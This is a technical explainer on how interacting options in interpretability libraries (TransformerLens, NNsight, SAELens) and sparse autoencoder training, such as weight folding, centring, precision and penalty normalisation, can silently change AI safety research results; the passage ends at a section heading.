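# How Interacting Options in Interpretability and Evaluation Tools Affect AI Safety Results

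## What a configuration is and when its options interact

Researchers who study the safety of AI models work with two kinds of software. Interpretability toolkits load a model, record the numbers that pass through it and help researchers find structure in them. Evaluation toolkits give a model questions or tasks and grade its responses, for instance by how often it refuses dangerous requests. Both kinds have many options, and the researcher either sets each one or leaves it at its default. The effect of one option often depends on the settings of the others. Two laboratories can therefore run what looks like the same test on the same model and get different results, and the difference may come from the tools.

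### What the tools work on

Most of the models are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector is hard to interpret directly, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

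*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, gives the basic form of an SAE. An encoder turns the model's activation x into a longer vector h = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Vh + c. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty that pushes most entries of h to zero. Each entry of h is called a latent, and ideally it matches one concept. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The options in this setup include the length of h (the SAE's width), the penalty weight λ, the activation function (here ReLU), and the layer that supplies x.

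A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researcher who found it, carries out a particular task. In evaluation, a judge is a language model that grades another model's responses, and the judge configuration is that model plus the prompt that instructs it. A scaffold is the program around the tested model that splits tasks, calls tools and combines outputs.

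A configuration is a choice of setting for every option in a tool or evaluation. The design space is the set of all possible configurations.

"Ablation" has two meanings in this literature. Component ablation tests what some part of a model does by replacing its activation, as the model runs, with zero, a mean or its value on another input. Karvonen and colleagues use it when they set the latents for a concept to zero and check whether the concept disappears. An ablation study compares a method's configuration with one in which a single part, such as a term of the training loss, is changed or removed, to see what that part contributes. The replacement value in a component ablation is itself an option, so an ablation study can test the effect of changing it.

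### Main effects and interactions

The main effect of an option is how much the score changes when a researcher switches that option, averaged over the settings of the other options. Two options interact when the effect of one depends on the setting of the other.

The smallest case has two options with two settings each, which makes four configurations. In an invented example, an SAE is trained with method A or B, at a sparse setting (L0 of 50) or a dense one (L0 of 200), and given a quality score out of 100. Each configuration has a two-digit label, in which the first digit gives the method (1 for A, 0 for B) and the second gives the sparsity (1 for dense, 0 for sparse).

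| | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | Y10 = 80 | Y11 = 66 |
| Method B | Y00 = 70 | Y01 = 72 |

The interaction is the difference between two differences:

interaction = (Y11 − Y01) − (Y10 − Y00) = (66 − 72) − (80 − 70) = −16

Method A scores 10 points higher than the other method at the sparse setting and 6 points lower at the dense one, so the interaction is −6 − 10 = −16. Calculating the effect of changing the setting for each method, then subtracting, gives the same result, since (66 − 80) − (72 − 70) is also −16. Many textbooks, like course notes from Purdue University, halve this number and would report −8, so readers need to know which convention each paper uses before comparing interactions.

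The main effect of the method here is the average of +10 and −6, which is +2. A paper that reported only this average would call A slightly better, which is true at neither setting. Real experiments produce the same pattern. Notes from West Virginia University describe a textbook experiment with an interaction of −29 in which one of the two factors has a main effect of only 1.

Some interactions are less serious than this because they depend on the scale of measurement. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, a review with mostly medical examples, define interaction as effects that do not simply add together, and whether they do can change with the units. They cite a study of lung cancer in which smoking alone multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos alone by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. If the extra risks add, the joint figure should be 30.9, and the data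 are statistically consistent with that. If the risks multiply, it should be 221.3, far above the observed figure. The same data show no clear interaction on the additive scale and a strong negative one on the multiplicative scale. Benchmark scores have the same ambiguity. A rise from 90% to 95% accuracy is a small step in percentage points, but it halves the errors.

Changing the scale cannot remove an interaction when the effect reverses. In another example from Berrington de González and Cox, women who had used one type of hormone-replacement therapy had 1.54 times the usual risk of endometrial cancer if their body mass index was below 25, and 0.67 times if it was 30 or more. The invented SAE table also shows a reversal. Berrington de González and Cox add that such reversals are relatively rare, and that a researcher who finds one should usually test whether chance could explain it. When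 the order of two tools reverses between settings, the claim that A beats B has to name the setting. It doesn't have to if rescaling can remove the interaction, because A then beats B in every setting and only the margin changes.

### Why changing one option at a time misses them

A natural way to explore a tool is to start from its defaults, change one option, record the score, put the option back and change the next. Suppose the default in the example is method B at the sparse setting, with a score of 70. Switching only the method to A raises the score to 80, and switching only the setting to dense raises it to 72. Making both changes gives 66, which is lower than the default, although a researcher who added the two gains would expect 82.

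No one could have predicted this from the three recorded scores. The interaction formula needs four numbers, but the procedure yields only three, which are compatible with any value of the fourth. Repeating the three runs a hundred times would only make the same three numbers more precise. Most ablation studies have this weakness because they remove one part at a time from a finished method and leave the rest unchanged.

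In *Do Interactions Matter?*, the statistician George Box (1989) used rabbits to illustrate an interaction. An empty hutch yields no young, and neither does a doe or a buck alone, so testing one animal at a time would suggest that neither has any effect, even though the two together can produce young. Box also described an experiment at the bearing manufacturer SKF that varied three features of a bearing in all eight combinations. The bearing's life rose fivefold when two of the features, the heat treatment and the fit of the outer ring, were increased together. Manufacturers had been making such bearings for decades, and Box suspected that they had missed the improvement because they varied one factor at a time.

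One-at-a-time testing misses a larger share of the possible configurations as the number of options grows. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) picture the design space as a cube with the default at its centre. Changing one option at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, where several options differ from the default at once. The points reached all lie on a sphere inside the cube, and that sphere fills about half of the cube's volume in three dimensions but only a quarter of one per cent in ten. Options in AI tools are often switches rather than continuous ranges, but coverage still shrinks in a similar way, and with ten two-way switches one-at-a-time testing covers only 11 of 1,024 configurations.

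Saltelli and colleagues list several reasons why researchers change one option at a time. Any change in the result is easy to interpret because it can only have come from that option. Changing many options together is also more likely to cause a crash, although Saltelli and colleagues count this as an advantage because crashes expose bugs. Changing one at a time is sound if the options' effects add, but a researcher cannot learn from one-at-a-time runs whether they do. NIST's *Process Improvement*, a chapter of the US standards institute's handbook of engineering statistics, describes industrial processes that run at poor settings for years even though engineers have optimised each factor individually.

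### How fast the space grows

Running every combination of options soon becomes impractical. A hypothetical study that covered 7 SAE architectures, 6 sparsity levels, 3 widths, 3 random seeds and the 26 layers of a mid-sized model would need 9,828 training runs. If the study then evaluated each SAE with 4 text collections, 5 random draws of examples, 2 models to write descriptions of the latents and 3 wordings of each description, those 120 combinations would bring the total to about 1.18 million evaluations.

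Real studies cover a small part of such a grid. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs, with seven architectures, three widths and a range of sparsities, at one layer in each of two models. The study was large for the field, but it doesn't show how the architectures would have ranked at other layers.

The number of possible pairwise interactions also grows, but more slowly than the grid. k options form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 options have 10 pairs and 20 options have 190. Researchers can estimate many of these interactions with a manageable number of runs by testing a carefully chosen fraction of the grid.

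### Impossible, silently wrong, or only different

Two settings are incompatible when each is valid alone but together they give either an error, which is harmless, or a wrong result. For example, a BatchTopK SAE has an option k that fixes the average number of active latents per token, whereas a standard ReLU SAE has no k and controls sparsity through the penalty λ. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared a BatchTopK SAE with k = 160 to a ReLU SAE with λ = 0.03. The effect of k is undefined for a ReLU SAE, so the four-cell formula does not apply, and a researcher has to compare the two SAEs on a shared measure such as L0.

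Wrong results without an error message do more damage. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tried five wordings of the prompt for a multiple-choice test. One of them left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses to it were truncated. Messing noticed this and excluded that wording. If the scorer had marked the truncated responses as wrong, the share of the variance due to prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%, and a parsing fault would have looked like a finding about language models.

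The same mistake can happen with numerical thresholds. Van der Ben and colleagues counted a latent as active if it ever exceeded 0.1 in Pythia-160M, but used a threshold of 100 for Apertus-8B, whose latents reach values in the hundreds and thousands. Using 0.1 for Apertus-8B would count latents as active even if their activity was negligible for that model, and the code would run without an error.

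Other settings have more than one reasonable option. The Pile and C4 are both general collections of web text, and two good language models may both be reasonable judges. If the result depends on which one a researcher picks, there is no bug to fix, and the fair report is the spread of results. Messing proposes that prompt wordings are interchangeable in this way only if they keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring mode the same. Asking the model to reason step by step before it answers fails that condition, since it may change what the test measures.

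A latent that scores well on web text and badly on computer code may have an unreliable score, or it may really be specific to web text. van der Ben and colleagues point out this ambiguity in their own results. Because of it, disagreement between two similar collections of text is a stronger sign of an unstable measurement than disagreement between two different kinds of text.

### Noise, sensitivity and validity

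Scores also vary when no option has changed, because a different random seed selects different examples or the judge samples a different reply. Researchers can measure this random noise by repeating the run. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored one fixed SAE with five different seeds, so any spread had to come from the metric. Averaging over more runs reduces the noise. Noise also limits which interactions researchers can detect, because an interaction combines four scores and carries the noise of all four.

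Adding more questions does not reduce sensitivity to choices. If one judge is stricter than another, scoring ten thousand more questions with the strict judge will give a precise estimate of its average but no information about the lenient judge's. The narrower error bar applies only to that one configuration. Messing therefore separates variation that shrinks with averaging within a design from variation that shrinks only with averaging across designs.

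Validity, or whether a score measures the right thing, is a separate matter. Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers score SAEs with proxy metrics, measurable quantities that stand in for the quality they care about. A proxy can be perfectly repeatable and still be useless. Chanin observes that an arbitrary function of an SAE's latents would pass a repeatability test if it always returned the same value. Testing validity requires outside knowledge, such as artificial data with known features or labels from human experts. Researchers can use statistics to measure how much two judges disagree, but not to determine which one is right.

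van der Ben and colleagues say plainly that they study reliability and not validity, and they treat the former as a precondition of the latter. That order seems right. A score that changes with the random draw cannot track anything stable, whereas a stable score has still to prove its worth.

### Four statistics for reliability

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how well repeated scores distinguish items. Suppose a researcher scores 200 latents several times, each time with a different sample of text. Scores vary between latents because some are easier to describe than others, and they vary within each latent because its score changes from one repeat to the next. The ICC is the between-latent variance divided by the sum of the between-latent and within-latent variances. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. By a common convention, values below 0.50 are poor, those from 0.50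 to 0.75 are moderate, and higher ones are good. Because the ICC is a ratio, it can also be low when the latents are nearly alike, even if each latent's score barely changes between repeats.

The Jaccard overlap of two selections is the number of items in both divided by the number in either. If two runs each pick their ten best latents and share four, the overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. Whether that is good depends on the size of the pool, so van der Ben and colleagues divide the overlap by the value expected from random picking, which is k/(2N − k) for k picks out of N. For ten picks out of 250, that value is about 0.02, so an overlap of 0.25 is roughly twelve times chance. They call this ratio the lift, and a lift of 1 means that the selections overlap no more than random picks would.

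Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how closely two metrics or two settings agree on the order of the same items. It is +1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. If one metric ranks four SAEs 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, the correlation is 0.6. This is weak evidence of agreement because four items have only 24 possible orders, so even a random ranking would match the first metric's exactly once in 24 tries on average.

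The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of repeated scores divided by their mean. It allows variability to be compared across metrics with different ranges. For example, a standard deviation of 0.02 is 2.5% of a mean of 0.80, but 20% of a mean of 0.10. When the mean is close to zero, the coefficient can be very large even if the absolute error is modest, so it is best read alongside the raw standard deviation and the size of the difference a researcher hopes to detect.

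## Libraries that load models and read their activations

Most interpretability studies begin with a choice of how to load the model. Researchers usually download open models from Hugging Face, a company whose transformers library provides standard code for running them. That code makes it easy to read a model's weights but harder to read its activations. Interpretability libraries therefore add hooks, named points in the computation where a researcher can record or replace an activation. Two libraries can load the same weights and produce the same predictions but return different activations at hooks with the same name.

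### Rewriting the model or wrapping it

TransformerLens, one of the older libraries of this kind, originally rewrote every model to fit a single class, HookedTransformer, so code that worked on one model worked on all of them. But someone had to reimplement each new architecture by hand. Larson (2026) adds in the release announcement, *TransformerLens 3.0*, that any divergence from the Hugging Face code could cause bugs.

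The NNsight library runs the original Hugging Face code and lets researchers read and edit activations as it runs. This preserves the model's exact behaviour, but also Hugging Face's inconsistent names for model parts. The list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama, so code written for one fails on the other. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) presents a thin wrapper around NNsight that gives the parts of more than 50 model variants the same names.

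TransformerLens 3.0 also switched to wrapping. Its new TransformerBridge class keeps the Hugging Face model and attaches the hooks through a short adapter for each architecture. Larson reports that version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families, while the bridge launched with support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

Wrapping a model avoids reimplementation mistakes, but the wrapper depends on Hugging Face's code, which sometimes changes. The larger difference between the old and new versions of TransformerLens is that HookedTransformer also rewrites the weights when it loads them.

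### How the weights change

In many transformers, each layer normalises the residual stream before using it. LayerNorm, the form that GPT-2 uses, subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned bias β. With vectors written as rows, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

n = (x − mean(x)) / sd(x)

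y = γ ⊙ n + β

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The next layer then computes yW + c from its weights W and bias c. The scale and bias are linear operations, so they can merge into that layer, as the library's notes, *further comments*, derive:

yW + c = n(diag(γ)W) + (βW + c) = nW′ + c′

This is called folding. Suppose x = (5, 1, 5, 1), so the mean is 3, the standard deviation is 2 and n = (1, −1, 1, −1). Let γ = (2, 1, 1, 3) and β = (0, 0, 0, 1), and let the next layer be one neuron with weights (1, 1, 3, 1) and no bias. Without folding, y is (2, −1, 1, −2) and the neuron's input is 2 − 1 + 3 − 2 = 2. With folding, the weights become (2, 1, 3, 3) and the bias becomes 1, so the input is 2 − 1 + 3 − 3 + 1 = 2. The neuron behaves identically, but a researcher who records the vector just after the norm gets (2, −1, 1, −2) without folding and (1, −1, 1, −1) with it.

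The order of the steps also matters, because the new bias has to come from the original W. If a programmer computed it from the scaled weights, the bias in this example would be 3 instead of 1, and the neuron's input would be 4.

Centring the writing weights subtracts the mean from each output vector of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the embeddings. The model never uses this mean, because LayerNorm subtracts it every time a layer reads the stream. For example, the vector (5, 1, 5, 1) becomes (2, −2, 2, −2). Its length falls from 7.2 to 4, but LayerNorm still turns it into (1, −1, 1, −1).

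The unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, per token. Centring this matrix makes the average logit zero, so logits of 4, 1 and 1 become 2, −1 and −1. The first token has a probability of about 91% either way, because the softmax function, which converts logits to probabilities, depends only on the differences between logits.

In the last default step, the library moves the constant bias in an attention layer's value vectors into the bias of the whole layer. Each attention head averages value vectors with weights that sum to 1, so a constant bias in every value vector passes through the average unchanged. The layer's output therefore stays the same, but the value vectors and the individual heads' outputs change.

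| Processing step | Activations that change | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Fold the norm's scale and bias | Vectors just after each norm | None |
| Centre the writing weights | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | None with LayerNorm |
| Centre the unembedding | Logits | None, if softmax directly follows |
| Fold the value biases | Value vectors, outputs of single heads | None |

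These equivalences hold in exact arithmetic. At low precision, rounding adds small differences.

### Models on which centring is wrong

Llama, Mistral and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean first. Centring the writing weights of such a model would therefore change its predictions. For example, RMSNorm (before its learned scale) turns (5, 1, 5, 1) into about (1.39, 0.28, 1.39, 0.28), but turns the centred vector (2, −2, 2, −2) into (1, −1, 1, −1).

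HookedTransformer avoids this by skipping the requested centring for RMSNorm models. In the version 2 source code, which TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%* reproduces, the loader still folds the scale of these models and logs a warning about the centring. A researcher who loaded GPT-2 and Llama with the same default settings therefore got a centred residual stream from GPT-2 and an uncentred one from Llama. A comparison of vector lengths between the two models would partly measure this difference.

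The version 3 code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) shows that the loader switches off other combinations in the same way. OLMo 2 applies its norms after each component instead of before, so the loader disables both folding and the centring of writing weights. The loader also skips folding for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks.

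Some models, such as Gemma 2, limit their logits by passing them through a curve that flattens at both ends. The loader doesn't centre the unembedding of these models. Centring it would change the output probabilities. For example, with a limit of 30, logits of 40 and 10 become 26.1 and 9.6, a gap of 16.5. If centring had first lowered both by 25, they would become 13.9 and −13.9, a gap of 27.7.

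All of these are incompatible options that would otherwise give wrong results without an error. The remaining problem is that a script that sets centring to "true" does not record whether the loader centred anything, and the warning that would show it is easy to miss in a long log.

### The new default in April 2026

Larson announced version 3.0 on April 17, 2026. HookedTransformer had folded the norms and centred both sets of weights by default, whereas TransformerBridge applies none of these steps unless the researcher asks for them. Old code still runs, because HookedTransformer remains available throughout version 3, with its old defaults. A paper that names only "TransformerLens 3.0" could therefore have used any of these settings:

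| Loading call | Weights |
|---|---|
| `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained` | Processed |
| `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers` | Original |
| The bridge, then `enable_compatibility_mode()` | Processed |
| The bridge, then `enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)` | Original |

The risk is greatest when a researcher updates an old project by changing only the loading line. TransformerLens' documentation conflicts on whether the old hook names still work after that change. *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* says they become available only after the compatibility call, in which case old code would stop with an error. The migration guide says they work on any bridge, and the class's source code registers aliases as it builds the object. At least some old names will therefore return activations from the unprocessed model without an error.

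### Which analyses need the old processing

The TransformerLens developers recommend compatibility mode for direct logit attribution, which splits a token's logit into contributions from individual components. The usual method multiplies each component's output by the token's column of the unembedding matrix, but that column includes the norm's scale only after folding. In the earlier neuron example, the fourth entry of n contributes −3 with the folded weights, while the original weights would incorrectly give −1.

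They also recommend it for the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model to see what the model would predict at that point. Whether the logit lens needs it depends on the code. If the code first passes the stream through the complete final norm, including its scale and bias, the original weights give the same probabilities as the folded ones. The original weights give wrong probabilities only if the code takes the shortcut of multiplying the stream directly by the unembedding.

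The developers also recommend compatibility mode for studying the length of the residual stream, because centring removes a mean that the model ignores, though this reason applies only to LayerNorm models. They advise against using the mode to compare logits or generated text with Hugging Face's, since the processing changes the logits. The `no_processing` setting provides the old hook names with the original weights, which is useful for tasks such as checking a new adapter.

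Another flag, off by default, replaces each head's query, key, value and output matrices with different matrices that have the same products. In version 2, turning it on for a model with rotary position encoding, which most recent models use, stops the program with an error. In those models, the products for queries and keys depend on token positions, so no fixed replacement exists.

### Documented traps

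Compatibility mode overwrites the model's weights, and the only way to restore them is to reload the model. If a notebook runs the same analysis before and after turning it on, the two runs use different weights, even though the model's variable name is the same.

The developers also warn against calling it twice, because the second call repeats the centring. In exact arithmetic this should change nothing, since the mean is already zero. Repeating the folding could make the weights wrong if the norm still held its old scale, because they would be multiplied by that scale twice. HookedTransformer avoids this by skipping norms that an earlier run has already folded.

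Hooks with the same name can also read activations from different places depending on the model. The hooks on the inputs to queries, keys and values return the residual stream before the norm in most models, but after attention in OLMo 2 and BERT-style models, because the norm is elsewhere in the block. DeepSeek V2, V3 and R1 don't have these hooks because they compress their keys and values together.

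The tokens may also differ. TransformerLens adds a start-of-text marker to each prompt by default, even for most models trained without one, because attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting state. The marker shifts every later token by one position. According to the library's documentation, off-by-one errors in token positions usually come from this option, typically when a researcher tokenises a fragment of a longer prompt separately.

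### When a layer's output changed type

A change to Hugging Face's code exposed a different weakness in wrapped models. Dumas reports that in version 4.54 of the transformers library, Qwen and Llama layers began returning a tensor (an array of numbers) instead of a tuple (a list-like container) with that tensor as its first item. The change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

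Code usually got the activations from the tuple with `output[0]`, which selects the tuple's first item. Indexing with `[0]` also works on a tensor, but it selects the first entry along the first dimension. For a layer's output, that entry holds the activations for the first prompt in the batch.

| | Layer returns a tuple | Layer returns a tensor |
|---|---|---|
| Code uses `output[0]` | Activations for all prompts | Activations for the first prompt only |
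| Code uses `output` | A tuple, which usually causes an error | Activations for all prompts |

Suppose a researcher runs eight prompts of 20 tokens each through a model whose residual stream has 4,096 entries. Before the change, `output[0]` has shape 8 × 20 × 4,096, and `output[0][:, -1]` gives the full vector at the last token of each prompt. After the change, `output[0]` has shape 20 × 4,096, and the same expression gives only 20 numbers, the last entry of each token's vector in the first prompt. Later code may fail on that shape, which would at least reveal the problem.

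Steering experiments can go wrong without any such sign. They add a vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse more often. Code that adds the vector to `output[0]` steered all eight prompts before the change, but steers only the first after it. The measured average effect could then fall to about an eighth of its true size, making the method look weak. A test with a single prompt would not reveal the fault, because that prompt is the whole batch.

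This is an interaction between the version of a library and one line of the researcher's code. nnterp avoids it with an accessor, `layers_output`, that returns a tensor whatever type the layer outputs.

### Using an SAE on activations from another loader

An SAE is only valid for activations like those it was trained on, but SAELens, a library for training and using SAEs, accepts any tensor with the right input dimension. The example in its documentation passes random vectors of 2,304 entries to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. SAELens also accepts activations from a differently processed copy of the same model, because they have the same dimension.

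Centring changes the set of active latents and L0, even though the model's predictions are identical. A latent with encoder weights w and bias b is active when w·x + b is above zero. Centring subtracts the mean m from every entry of x, which lowers this value by m times the sum of the weights in w. If a latent has a value of 0.8 on the original activations, m is 0.5 and the weights sum to 2, its value on centred activations is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so it is inactive. Another latent whose weights have a negative sum could become active at the same token.

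The opposite mismatch, running an SAE on uncentred activations after training it on centred ones, can also cause errors. If every training activation vector had a mean of zero, the sum of a latent's encoder weights did not affect the training loss, so it can have any value. On uncentred activations, that arbitrary sum can change the latent's activation. The mean also adds to the measured reconstruction error, because the decoder was trained to reconstruct centred vectors.

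The damage this does depends on the model and the hook. For GPT-2, it depends on how large the residual stream's mean is compared with its other variation. For an RMSNorm model, there may be no damage if the SAE reads the residual stream, because the loader skips the centring and folding doesn't change the stream. An SAE that reads the vector just after a norm can be affected in both kinds of model, since folding removes that norm's scale. A researcher can test for this by measuring the SAE's reconstruction error on the same text under both loaders. A published SAE should come with a record of how its makers loaded the model, since the loading options add to the SAE's own training options.

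### Numerical precision

The float32 format stores numbers to about seven significant digits, while bfloat16 uses half the memory but keeps only two or three. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* lists how much the bridge's outputs can normally differ from Hugging Face's. In float32, the difference is typically below 0.00005, and the developers consider anything above 0.0001 suspicious. In bfloat16, they consider differences of up to 0.01 normal.

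These limits assume that both sides use "eager" attention, which computes the attention pattern in explicit steps so that hooks can record it. Hugging Face's default is a faster method that performs the operations in a different order. For that method in float32, the limit in the debugging guide is 0.0005, while the figure in TransformerLens's source code for the bridge is about 0.001. A discrepancy that is likely a bug with eager attention could be ordinary rounding with the default.

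To tell bugs from rounding errors, the developers recommend repeating the comparison in float64, which keeps about 16 digits. Rounding errors should shrink by roughly eight orders of magnitude, but an error caused by a bug stays the same size.

Precision also interacts with weight processing. Folding multiplies each weight by a scale and rounds the product, and in bfloat16 each rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4%. HookedTransformer logs a warning when a researcher combines folding with reduced precision, and recommends loading the model without processing. The timing of the conversion to bfloat16 can also affect results. *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16* (Bakshi, 2025) compares a model converted during loading with one converted just afterwards. Their intermediate activations and final outputs differed, and Bakshi could not explain why.

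In mixture-of-experts models, a router scores the subnetworks, or experts, for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding error can change which one is used and send the token through different weights. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test on Mixtral in half precision, in which the errors in the logits had a standard deviation of around 0.002 compared with the default model. That figure summarises many tokens, and the errors may be much larger at the few where the expert changed. A single change of expert could alter the result of a circuit study of one prompt. The developers suggest skipping the weight processing or using a more precise format.

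Hardware and batching can also change results. The TransformerLens source code contains a warning that Apple's graphics processors may produce incorrect results without an error message. Bergson is a library that computes gradients for individual examples. Bergson's *Numerical Stability* describes models for which an example's gradients change with the other examples in its batch, because some fast attention methods are not deterministic. The library includes a diagnostic that tries progressively stricter settings and reports which ones a model needs.

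### What automatic checks can catch

nnterp runs four tests whenever it loads a model. They check that each part's output has the expected shape, that attention probabilities sum to 1, that interventions change the model's output, and that skipping layers preserves causality. Dumas reports that these tests caught the transformers 4.54 change on the first day. He calls them sanity checks and not guarantees, and notes that subtle bugs may remain in the attention hooks or in how nnterp identifies a model's parts. An intervention at the wrong layer would also change the output, so it could pass the third test.

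TransformerLens checks each new adapter more extensively. Its *Contributing* describes a first phase that compares the bridge's outputs with Hugging Face's and requires a score of 100%. Two later phases cover the hooks and the weight processing, and each requires 75%. The tests for equal logits and equal loss must also pass. A fourth phase scores the quality of generated text, but a low score never causes a model to fail. The developers acknowledge that an adapter can pass with a real bug, such as a wrong default for the start-of-text marker.

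TransformerLens also tests for interactions directly. Its `transformer_lens.benchmarks.granular_weight_processing` module runs each processing step alone and then in combination with others. The debugging guide instead has developers switch individual flags until one causes a difference, which could miss a fault that appears only when two steps are on together.

The older loader, HookedTransformer, is tested less thoroughly. According to the contributing guide, the project has suspended HookedTransformer's acceptance tests, which run full models from end to end, because the tests interfered with each other, so changes to the class now get essentially no testing at that level. Much published work relies on HookedTransformer, and a researcher repeating an old experiment is safer installing the library version the experiment used than running the old call in a newer one.

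Folding and centring preserve predictions by design, so matching predictions can't show whether the activations are the ones an SAE or a circuit analysis requires. To check that, a researcher has to compare the activations, for instance by running the same sentence through both loaders and comparing the vectors at the hook the analysis uses.

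## Options in training a sparse autoencoder

Training an SAE on a model's activations adds another set of options, including the architecture, sparsity, width, random seed and amount of training text. Some of these options interact so strongly that the same value can have very different effects in two training scripts.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, write the SAE in a form that covers most current versions:

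a = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ_s L_s + λ_p L_p

Here a contains the activations of the latents, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction x̂. The term L_s penalises active latents, and L_p helps revive dead latents, which no longer activate on any token. The function σ determines which latents are active, and the main architectures differ mostly in σ and L_s.

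A ReLU SAE is trained with an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activations. This penalty falls when fewer latents are active, but also when activations get smaller, so the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly each concept is present.

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the others to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. BatchTopK keeps the b × k largest across a batch of b tokens, so some tokens can use more than k latents and others fewer. With k = 100 and 4,096 tokens in a batch, it keeps the 409,600 largest activations.

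JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ and sets any value below it to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) trains these SAEs with an L0 penalty, which counts the active latents. Moving a threshold slightly usually leaves the count unchanged, so the ordinary gradient is zero. The gradient is instead estimated from values in a small window around the threshold. The width of this window is an option called the bandwidth. Too small a bandwidth makes the estimate noisy, and too large a bandwidth makes it biased.

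A Matryoshka SAE adds up the losses of several nested SAEs. With levels of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, the first 4,096 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 8,192, then all of them. This pushes general concepts into the early latents.

Many options therefore exist only for some architectures. These are the main ones in SAELens, according to Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the library's training guide:

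| Architecture | Sparsity option | Further options |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | `l1_coefficient` | Exponent of the penalty |
| TopK and BatchTopK | `k`, 100 by default | None |
| JumpReLU | `l0_coefficient` | Initial threshold, bandwidth, form of the penalty |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | `k` | Widths of the nested levels |
| Matching pursuit | Residual threshold, maximum iterations | Stopping rule for repeated latents |

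### Why a coefficient needs its normalisation setting

Many training scripts rescale the activations before the SAE receives them. Suppose a script multiplies every activation by c, and the decoder directions all have length 1. Any SAE for the original activations has an exact counterpart for the rescaled ones, with the same weights but with biases and thresholds multiplied by c. Its latent activations and reconstruction are c times those of the original SAE.

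The squared error grows by c². The L1 penalty grows only by c, and the L0 penalty stays the same because the same latents are active. With a new coefficient λ′, the two losses become:

L1: c²‖x − x̂‖² + λ′c‖a‖₁

L0: c²‖x − x̂‖² + λ′‖a‖₀

The best SAE stays the same if the whole loss is multiplied by c². For L1 this requires λ′c = c²λ, so λ′ = cλ, and for L0 it requires λ′ = c²λ.

For example, suppose one latent points exactly along a concept that has strength 10 on one token and 1.5 on another. With an L1 coefficient of λ, the best activation a for strength s minimises (s − a)² + λa, which gives a = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. Tripling the activations changes the strengths to 30 and 4.5:

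| Activations and L1 coefficient | Latent on strong token | Latent on weak token |
|---|---|---|
| Original, λ = 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Tripled, λ = 4 | 28 | 2.5 |
| Tripled, λ = 12 | 24 | 0 |

With the old coefficient, the latent activates on both tokens. Tripling the coefficient restores the original solution, except that the activation scales from 8 to 24.

With an L0 penalty, activating the latent adds λ to the loss and removes a squared error of s². At λ = 4, the latent stays off on the weak token, where s = 1.5, because s² is only 2.25. Tripling s to 4.5 raises s² to 20.25, so the latent would turn on at both λ = 4 and λ = 12. It would stay off at λ = 36, nine times the original penalty.

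The condition on decoder length is necessary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that without it, an SAE could halve its latents' activations and double the length of its decoder directions. This would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction or which latents are active.

Training scripts can scale activations very differently. Suppose one script gives activations an average length of 1 and another gives them an average length equal to the square root of their number of entries. If each activation has 2,304 entries, the second script's activations are 48 times as long on average. An L1 coefficient of 5 in the first script then corresponds to 240 in the second, and an L0 coefficient of 5 corresponds to 11,520. A coefficient therefore can't be interpreted unless the researcher also reports the normalisation setting.

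The k of a TopK SAE doesn't need to change when all activations are multiplied by a positive constant c, because the same ones are still the largest. JumpReLU's thresholds and bandwidth do need to change, in proportion to c. Rajamanoharan and colleagues recommend a bandwidth of 0.001 for activations with a mean square of 1, whereas *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, uses 1.0 for both the bandwidth and the initial threshold. Both bandwidths can be right for their own data.

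The derivation shows which SAE has the lowest loss, but training may not reach it. If a script rescales the activations but keeps the old initial thresholds, the thresholds start at a different size relative to the activations, and training may end at a different solution.

### Settings that belong together

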